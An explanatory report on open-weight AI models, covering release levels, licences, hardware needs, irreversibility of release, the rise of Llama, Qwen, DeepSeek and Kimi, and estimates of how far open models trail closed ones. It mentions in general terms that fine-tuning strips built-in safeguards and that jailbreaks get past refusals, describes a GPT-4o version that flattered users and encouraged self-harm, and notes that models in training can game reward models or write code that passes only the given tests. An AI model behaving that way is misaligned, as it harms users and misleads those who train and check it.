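# Open-weight AI models, independent research and misuse risk

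## What open weights are and what changes when they are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service, as Anthropic does with Claude. Some companies do both. OpenAI sells access to its closed GPT models, and in August 2025 also published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months.

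*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open models decentralise power and make safety research possible, but that people can also alter them freely, use them without oversight and share copies that cannot be recalled. Specialists disagree about whether the benefits or the risks should decide policy. Some would exempt open models from rules that bind closed ones. Others, including Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), would have developers release an advanced model only if there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable.

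### What the weights are

To run a language model, software cuts the user's text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers and passes the numbers through a series of layers. *QwQ-32B*, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in March 2025, has 64 layers. In each layer, the software multiplies the incoming numbers by the weights and combines the results. After the last layer, it calculates a score for every piece of text that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the text, while the weights stay fixed once training is over.

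Training is the slow and expensive part of making a model. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights each time it predicts wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a set of files. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, the download for Qwen's *QwQ-32B* is fourteen large files totalling about 65.6 gigabytes (GB), plus a few small ones for the vocabulary and settings.

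Someone who uses a model through an API, the interface to a model on another party's computers, never has access to the weights. They send text to those computers, which hold the weights, run the model and return an answer. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a computer they choose and needs nothing more from the developer.

### Open-weight and open-source

Bengio and colleagues rank models by how openly they are released. At the lowest level are models that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next are models that people can use only inside one application, such as the image generator Midjourney, followed by models with an API. At the fourth level, the API also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. OpenAI offers this for GPT-5. The fifth level is open-weight models, such as Llama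 4 and DeepSeek's R1. At the top two levels, the developer also publishes the training data and code. The lower of these places limits on use, as the BigScience collaboration did with its model BLOOM, and the higher has no limits.

Most open-weight models are not fully open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to alter and redistribute it, and the counterpart for a model would include the data and code that produced the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, cites two attempts at a standard, by the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation. In both, openness is a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licence.

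A model released with more of its components does not necessarily have a more permissive licence. Meta publishes Llama's weights under a restrictive licence, with code for running the model but none for training it. Qwen released QwQ-32B under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but the download does not include training data or training code. BLOOM's release includes both, but its licence limits what users may do.

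How much the gaps matter depends on the purpose. A scientist without the data and training code cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what text it learned from, but someone who only wants to use the model, even harmfully, needs little beyond the weights. Licence terms are a weak barrier to misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military has used Meta's models, a use that Meta's licence explicitly prohibits.

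### What a download allows

Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model runs. A researcher can look for patterns in the activations that go with a particular concept or behaviour, then change them and see how the answer changes. An ordinary API returns only the finished text, so an outside researcher has to guess at what happened inside the model. Tse and colleagues note that some work on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings) and on alignment (making models act as intended) is impossible without access to the weights.

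They can also fine-tune the model without asking anyone. Bengio and colleagues mention models adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, markets that a large developer may never serve. A closed developer that sells fine-tuning runs it on its own computers, where it can inspect a customer's data and turn the customer away. That control is imperfect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that several experiments brought out harmful behaviour in closed models through their fine-tuning APIs.

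A downloaded model also stays the same. The developer of a closed model can update or retire it at any time, so a researcher may be unable to repeat last year's experiment on the same model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this stability and privacy among the advantages of running a model oneself. A hospital, for example, can process patient records without sending them to another company. The model also works without an internet connection.

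Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use the same access to study an open model closely and find weaknesses that similar closed models share. If attackers searched a closed model directly, its provider would be better placed to notice and stop them.

### Which safeguards survive

Developers protect models with two kinds of safeguards. Built-in safeguards become part of the weights during training, when the developer teaches the model to refuse requests such as help with a weapon, or leaves dangerous material out of the training text. External safeguards are added around the model. Filters check what users ask and what the model answers, staff look for patterns of abuse, and the company closes the accounts of people who break its rules.

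When a model's weights are released, the only safeguards that necessarily come with them are those built into the model. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, and businesses that build products on the model may find them useful, but Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off. The developer also cannot ban users, because people do not need accounts to run the model themselves. An API provider can label all the text and images it generates as machine-made, but a person running the model at home can leave the labels off.

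The built-in safeguards still work on the day of release, and Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them. Someone with both can remove them by training the model further. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removal laborious. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users also get past the refusals of closed models with wordings known as jailbreaks, but these don't change the weights, and the provider can respond with a new filter or a retrained model.

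Safeguards can also be weakened by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, as do Tse and colleagues. Standard tests often miss the change, according to Özcan and colleagues, so a company could adapt an open model for customer service and never learn that it had made the model less safe.

### No recall, and no view of use

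Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model from everyone who uses it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Every user reached the model through OpenAI's computers, so when OpenAI went back to the earlier version, the change applied to all of them. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but nobody could have made them delete the copies they already had. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than three million a month.

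If Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub removes a model, casual users may fail to find it, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier. A determined person can still get a copy that someone else saved or posted elsewhere. A company that keeps a model closed can therefore open it later if it proves harmless, but releasing the weights is irreversible, even if the model proves dangerous. This is the main reason safety researchers want models tested before release, including for what they can do after hostile fine-tuning.

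A developer that releases a model's weights loses sight of how people use it, because they can run it on their own computers. Every API request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can keep records, spot a customer who repeatedly asks for malicious code, and cut that customer off. A model on a private machine sends nothing back, so its developer knows roughly how many times people have downloaded the files, but very little about who they are or what they do with them.

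Tse and colleagues concede that API providers also have only a narrow view of what their customers do with the output. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can monitor their own customers even though the developer cannot. Still, decentralised use makes it hard to study how far an open model has spread or what effects it has had. This limits the evidence on both sides of the policy dispute, because misuse and benefits can both go unnoticed.

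### How large a computer it takes

Publishing a model's weights makes it available but doesn't guarantee that a given person can use it, a distinction central to Solaiman and colleagues' paper. Whether someone can use the model depends largely on how much memory its weights take up, which is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter.

QwQ-32B has 32.5 billion parameters. Qwen distributes them at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each:

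32.5 billion × 2 bytes = 65 GB

That is close to the 65.6 GB of the actual files. It is also possible to round every weight to a coarser value that takes only 4 bits, half a byte, usually at some cost in quality:

32.5 billion × 0.5 bytes = 16.25 GB

The software company LM Studio did roughly this within days of the release. Willison's *QwQ-32B* lists the company's compressed files at 17.2 to 34.8 GB. Running a model takes about 20% more memory than storing it, by Solaiman and colleagues' rule of thumb, and very long texts add to that.

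NVIDIA's top consumer graphics card has 32 GB of memory (NVIDIA, *GeForce RTX 5090*). GLM-5.3, a much larger open-weight model that Z.ai released in 2026, has 753 billion parameters. An 8-bit copy takes up about 756 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter (JANGQ-AI, *GLM-5.3-FP8*). A 4-bit version still needs about 465 GB, more than half the size of the 8-bit copy, because only some of its weights are compressed (vLLM's guide, *GLM-5.3*).

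| Model and form | Weights | With 20% added | 32 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, 16-bit | 65 GB | 78 GB | 3 |
| QwQ-32B, 4-bit | 16 GB | 20 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3, 8-bit | 756 GB | 907 GB | 29 |
| GLM-5.3, partly 4-bit | 465 GB | 558 GB | 18 |

A hobbyist with a good gaming computer can run the compressed QwQ-32B. Even the older RTX 4090 would be enough, since it has 24 GB of memory according to CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils GeForce RTX 5090, 5080, 5070 Ti and 5070 GPUs*. The hardware is getting more expensive, judging by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices overall had risen 35% in three months.

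The vLLM guide recommends running GLM-5.3 on a single server with eight H200 chips, which are data-centre processors with 141 GB of memory each. This is more practical than connecting 29 gaming cards. Solaiman and colleagues priced an H200 at about $32,000 in early 2025, so the eight chips alone would cost roughly $256,000. A company, a government agency or a well-equipped university can buy such a server, and a smaller group can rent one from a cloud provider.

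Changing a model takes more memory than running it, because training stores several additional numbers for each weight. Solaiman and colleagues give a figure of 3.25 terabytes (3,250 GB) for full fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about four times the 810 GB that its weights take up at 16 bits. If the same ratio holds for other models, QwQ-32B would need about 260 GB, which a university laboratory could afford, as could an individual renting a few data-centre chips for a while. GLM-5.3, at about 1.5 terabytes in 16-bit form, would need around 6 terabytes, or six of those eight-chip servers. Methods that train only a small share of the weights need less memory for both models, but sometimes give weaker results.

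Tse and colleagues infer that the danger from tampering with the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That seems right for the tampering itself, but only the first actor to do it needs those resources. Everyone else can download the result, as the paper acknowledges. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The version counts exclude any that people made and kept private.

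## Llama, Qwen2.5 and QwQ-32B: how open models approached the frontier

The largest of Meta's first Llama models, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI made available for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, and in Moonshot's own tests it trails only two closed models. Meta led open-model developers for most of the period between these releases, until Chinese companies overtook it. Later models have far surpassed the scores from 2023 to 2025, but those scores show how close open models came to closed ones at each stage.

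### Llama, from a leak to 405 billion parameters

Meta's researchers built the first LLaMA in four sizes, starting at 7 billion parameters, and trained these fairly small models on an unusually large amount of text. According to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), they did this because a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one for the same computing budget. A small model is also cheaper to run.

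*LLaMA* (2023) reported that its 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests. The 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, though it did worse than both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta trained the models only on publicly available text, which showed other groups that they could build a competitive model without private data.

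At first Meta shared LLaMA's weights only with approved researchers and government organisations. About a week later, on 3 March 2023, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and copies spread through AI communities. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta intended to continue its open research anyway. The leak showed early on that a developer cannot control weights by choosing who receives them, because a single recipient can pass them on to everyone.

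Other researchers quickly built on LLaMA. A Stanford group fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers it had generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to *Large Language Models* (2024). The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as a commercial chatbot did, and the group put the total cost at under $600. Alpaca was an early case of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

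Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. This time anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and most companies could use them commercially. Unlike an ordinary open-source licence, it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice Meta's biggest rivals, to get Meta's permission. It also banned using Llama 2's outputs to improve a competing language model.

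Llama 2 was much less capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023. When Meta announced Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded that Llama 2 had only been comparable to an older generation of models (BusinessGhana, *Meta unveils Llama 3 1 its biggest and best open source model*). The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, using 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips.

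*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama 3's quality as comparable to GPT-4's across many tasks. Meta also compared Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model. Llama scored 88.6 on MMLU to GPT-4o's 88.7, and 89.0 on the programming test HumanEval to GPT-4o's 90.2, according to beecom.pages.dev's *Meta Releases Llama 3 1 405B Its Biggest Open Source Ai Model*. The HumanEval gap amounts to two of the test's 164 problems. GPT-4o had a clearer lead on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 76.6 to Llama's 73.8.

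These were the developer's own comparisons on a few well-known tests, and they did not measure everything users valued in GPT-4o, such as its ability to talk and interpret images. Still, no previous downloadable text model had come this close to the best closed ones. Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

### Qwen2.5 and its range of sizes

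Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 with open weights in seven sizes: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The team had increased the training text from 7 trillion tokens in Qwen2 to 18 trillion, focusing on knowledge, programming and mathematics. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they used existing language models to filter and classify this text. They then fine-tuned the models on more than a million examples. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) presents the 72-billion-parameter model as competitive with Llama's 405-billion-parameter model, which is over five times larger.

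Qwen released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It licensed the 3-billion-parameter model for research only, and required services with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission to use the 72-billion-parameter model.

Alibaba sold Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus only through its cloud service, and in January 2025 it added the stronger Qwen2.5-Max on the same terms. That month it also published versions of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models that could handle a million tokens at once. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) lists both under Apache 2.0, while the matching Turbo model was available only through an API.

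The range of sizes suited researchers for several reasons, most obviously cost. At 2 bytes per parameter, the smallest model's weights need 1 GB of memory and the 7-billion-parameter model's need about 15 GB, which a good gaming graphics card can hold. The 32-billion-parameter model fits on a single 80 GB data-centre chip. A student can fine-tune a small model dozens of times with different data or random starting points to check whether a result is reliable, while doing the same with Llama 3.1 405B would take a cluster.

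Because Qwen trained all seven models in a similar way, a researcher can repeat an experiment at each size and see whether an effect grows or disappears as models get larger. Llama 3.1 had no model between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Qwen team said it had brought back the 3-, 14- and 32-billion sizes because they were cost-effective for people with limited resources and under-represented among open models.

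The team also published each size in two forms, a base model and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. A researcher can add a single kind of training to the base model and measure the effect. However, other researchers later found signs that Qwen2.5's training data included some popular mathematics questions.

### DeepSeek-R1 and automatically checked answers

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model: a model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. It did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI hid most of the intermediate work from users and said little about how it trained the model.

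In January 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight counterpart to o1, with a paper describing how to make such a model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and let everyone read its full reasoning. On 27 January, NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors questioned whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

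The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics, the developer can collect problems with known answers and use a program to compare the model's final answer with the correct one, so nobody has to write worked solutions or judge the reasoning.

DeepSeek's version of this, called group relative policy optimization, has the model answer each problem several times. Suppose it makes eight attempts and gets two right. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each attempt then receives an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

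advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

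DeepSeek first applied this directly to its base model, V3, with no worked examples. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, known as cold-start data, and then applied reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by the partly trained model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning for both reasoning and general helpfulness.

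DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller open models. Four were Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek trained them only on R1's written solutions, without reinforcement learning.

To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with large-scale reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size distilled from a stronger model scored 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation than from their own reinforcement learning, at least with that amount of training. It added that surpassing the teacher model might still need larger models and more reinforcement learning.

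### QwQ-32B

Two months later, in March 2025, the Qwen team released QwQ-32B, which showed much larger gains from reinforcement learning at the same model size. The team built it from Qwen2.5, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. Qwen lists two kinds of training after the initial training on ordinary text. These are supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning. In its announcement, the team credited R1's use of cold-start data and multi-stage training, and it took a similar approach.

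QwQ-32B began reinforcement learning from a cold-start version, a model that could already write out its reasoning. In the first stage, the team gave it only mathematics and programming tasks. For a mathematics problem, a checker compared the final answer with the known solution. For a programming problem, a server ran the model's code on test cases and reported whether it passed. The team did not use a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. A model in training can learn to score well on a reward model without solving the problem. This is harder with answer checks and code tests, though a model can still sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning or write code that passes only the tests provided.

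Scores in both subjects kept rising during this stage. The team then added a shorter stage for general abilities, with rewards from a general reward model and some rule-based checks. Alibaba Cloud reports that the model improved at following instructions, matching human preferences and working as an agent (using tools and adapting to the results). The team said that performance in mathematics and programming did not drop significantly.

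In the scores that Qwen and DeepSeek published in early 2025, QwQ-32B came close to R1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and was well ahead of o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 32.5 billion | 32.5 billion | 79.5% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.8% | 65.9% |
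| o1-mini | not published | not published | 63.6% | 53.8% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | about 32 billion | about 32 billion | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | about 70 billion | about 70 billion | 70.0% | 57.5% |

The 2024 AIME had 30 questions across two exams, so the 0.3-point difference between QwQ-32B and R1 is less than a tenth of one question, averaged over many attempts. That is far too small to rank them. R1's lead in programming is larger but still modest.

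Willison (2025) quotes the Qwen team's comparison of QwQ-32B's 32 billion parameters with R1's 671 billion, about twenty times as many. This ratio overstates the difference in computation. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many separate blocks of weights called experts. It uses only a few experts for each token, so it computes with 37 billion parameters at a time, not many more than QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B mainly saves memory, because R1 needs every expert to be available, even those the next token doesn't use. At the precisions in which the two companies published them, R1's weights take up about ten times as much space as QwQ-32B's, and only QwQ-32B could run on a home computer.

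Without the training data and code, other researchers could not rerun QwQ-32B's training. Many skilled groups copied the general method, but they had to find their own training problems and settings.

### Llama 4 and Meta's change of course

Meta's response to these models went badly. In April 2025 it released two mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters) and Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion). It also described a larger one, Behemoth, but never published its weights.

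Meta promoted Maverick by citing a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. However, Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and the public version ranked much lower when the site added it. Some people also accused Meta of training on test questions, but nobody proved it, and a Meta executive denied it at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

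Zuckerberg then spent billions of dollars reorganising Meta's AI work and recruited a new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. Its first model, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026 and was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier open-source strategy. Llama had by then received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

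Meta kept that promise within months. On 10 August it released a model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, an improved version of its best model, which it had closed in April. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the release as version 1.2 of that line. Many developers can use it for free under what Meta calls limited commercial terms.

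Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token, and can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers. Together the computers have 1,024 GB of memory. The weights need 816 GB at one byte per parameter, or roughly 980 GB with the usual 20% overhead, so the claim is plausible even without heavy compression. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that the model met the company's own thresholds for release.

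The word "US" in the title reflects how much had changed since Llama 3.1. By October, several Chinese companies had released larger open models.

### DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presented two models that can take a million tokens of text into account at once. On standard reasoning tests, the larger one, V4-Pro, did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but slightly worse than their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From these results, DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. The estimate covers only reasoning, and V4-Pro also trailed leading closed models in tests of general knowledge and agent work.

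Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). In the launch post on Kimi's website, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall, but said it beat the other models in its comparison. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to a Taiwanese report, TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot distributes the model already compressed. Even so, it would take two servers with eight H200 chips each to hold it.

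Before Qwen3.8, Alibaba's largest models, which it named Max, were available only through an API. They included Qwen-Max-0428 in 2024 and Qwen2.5-Max in 2025. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max as a service on 3 August 2026 and released weights for it ten days later. The company claimed scores comparable to Fable 5's, and sometimes better. On Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, the model ranked highest among Chinese models for text but behind several of Anthropic's, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) reports.

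| Model | Weights public | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | by June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 103 billion |
| Qwen3.8 | 13 August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion |

The downloadable version of Qwen3.8 lacks some features of the paid one. It handles only text, always reasons before answering and has a standard context of about 262,000 tokens, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The cloud version adds image input, quick answers without reasoning, a million-token context and built-in tools. The strongest form of Qwen is therefore still available only through an API, although the core model is open.

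Alibaba's figures also show where models were improving in 2026. Between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks, rose from 74.5 to 86.6. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that had separated good models from weak ones in 2024, rose only from 92.4 to 92.6, with little room left to improve.

### Why open models caught up

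One cause is that developers publish methods and others reuse them. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes Qwen2's architecture as similar to Llama 3's, and both models used components from earlier public papers by other groups. DeepSeek later trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer (the rule for updating weights during training) that Moonshot had helped to adapt for large models. K3 uses a form of attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones) that DeepSeek developed in 2024.

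*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides direct evidence that such borrowing helps. Its developer tested Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's published method for storing the history of a long text in a fixed amount of memory. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, using it in place of the similar method from Qwen3-Next raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points and a general knowledge score by 5, so the developer adopted it. Moonshot has also released software it used to train K3, including a system for spreading experts across many chips. Closed developers can read all of this too, but they keep more of their own advances private. Published methods are therefore a better explanation for how open developers improve together than for why they would gain on the leaders.

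Distillation narrows the gap more directly, since a follower can learn from the leader's outputs without repeating the leader's research. IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* calls data from larger GPT models essential to Alpaca and Vicuna, another early chatbot based on Llama. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is the best evidence, because it compared distillation with reinforcement learning at the same size. Meta made distillation easier with Llama 3.1 by changing its licence to let people use Llama's outputs to improve other models.

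It is disputed how much the leading Chinese models benefited from the outputs of closed American ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but denied including them deliberately. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even if accurate, these figures don't show how much the exchanges improved any model. Companies also commonly distill their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them into one model.

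Efficiency has let companies with fewer chips compete. A standard rough estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is 6 × active parameters × training tokens:

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

By this estimate, the main training of V4-Pro, a much stronger model, took roughly a quarter of the computation, mostly because V4-Pro activates so few of its parameters at once. The formula leaves out failed experiments and later stages such as reinforcement learning, so it understates the computation needed to develop either model. Running V4-Pro with a million tokens of context also takes 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text.

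Other Chinese developers report similar gains. In a statement, 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot says that it did not have abundant computing power and that new methods gave K3 about 2.5 times as much capability per unit of computation as the earlier K2. DoNews' *Qwen3.8-Max* reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Flash, an open model with 125 billion parameters, for a ninth of its predecessor's cost. Both figures come from the companies themselves. Efficiency can explain how DeepSeek and Moonshot keep pace on smaller budgets, but American developers have become more efficient too, so it would narrow the gap only if the Chinese companies improved faster.

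The last cause is commercial strategy, which determines whether a company releases a strong model's weights. When Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max closed, the best Qwen available for download was weaker than the best one Alibaba had. Some of the progress of open models in 2026 came from companies deciding to publish their flagships. Alibaba opened its first Max model about two weeks after Moonshot opened K3, which looks like a response to competition, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

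The licences suggest how these companies expect to make money. Qwen3.8's licence lets anyone use, change and host the model, but a business that sells access to models or AI work assistants needs Alibaba's permission once its corporate group earns more than $50 million over twelve months. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. K3's licence has similar conditions with different thresholds. Both are stricter than QwQ-32B's Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba and Moonshot can gain users and outside developers from a free download while charging the large hosting companies that would otherwise undercut their cloud services.

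## How far open models trail closed ones

DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. Outside researchers' estimates of the lag for open models in general in 2026 range from about two months to ten. These estimates differ because the researchers used different tests, defined catching up differently, and started counting from different models.

### Looking back and looking forward

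In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were about a year behind closed ones. TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the same Llama model 71 days behind.

Both figures can be right. Epoch started from GPT-4, released in March 2023, and measured how long an open model took to match it. Raschka started from the release of Llama's weights in July 2024 and looked for the first closed model with an equal or higher score. Seventy-one days before the Llama release was 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Closed models had improved slowly in the months after GPT-4, so an open model that was late to match GPT-4 was soon close to GPT-4o as well.

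Epoch's 16 months is a forward-looking lag: when will an open model match this closed one? Raschka's 71 days is a backward-looking lag: how old is the closed model that this open one matches? Nobody can measure the forward lag for today's best closed models, because no open model has matched them yet. Most current estimates therefore look back:

lag = release date of the open weights − date a closed model first reached the same score

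DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's reasoning model, on several tests:

20 January 2025 − 12 September 2024 = 130 days ≈ 4.3 months

A backward-looking lag leaves out whatever closed developers have achieved since they reached the open model's level. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same method to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already out and scored 60, but the lag would have been the same if it had scored 55 or 90.

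### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. The benchmarks cover areas such as mathematics, conceptual reasoning and work with long texts. Epoch fits one statistical model to all the results so that it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On this scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 128, ranked second of 67 models when it came out and now ranks 169th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*.

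In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its note on methods gives a more precise average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and an average gap of 7 points. At times there was no gap. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

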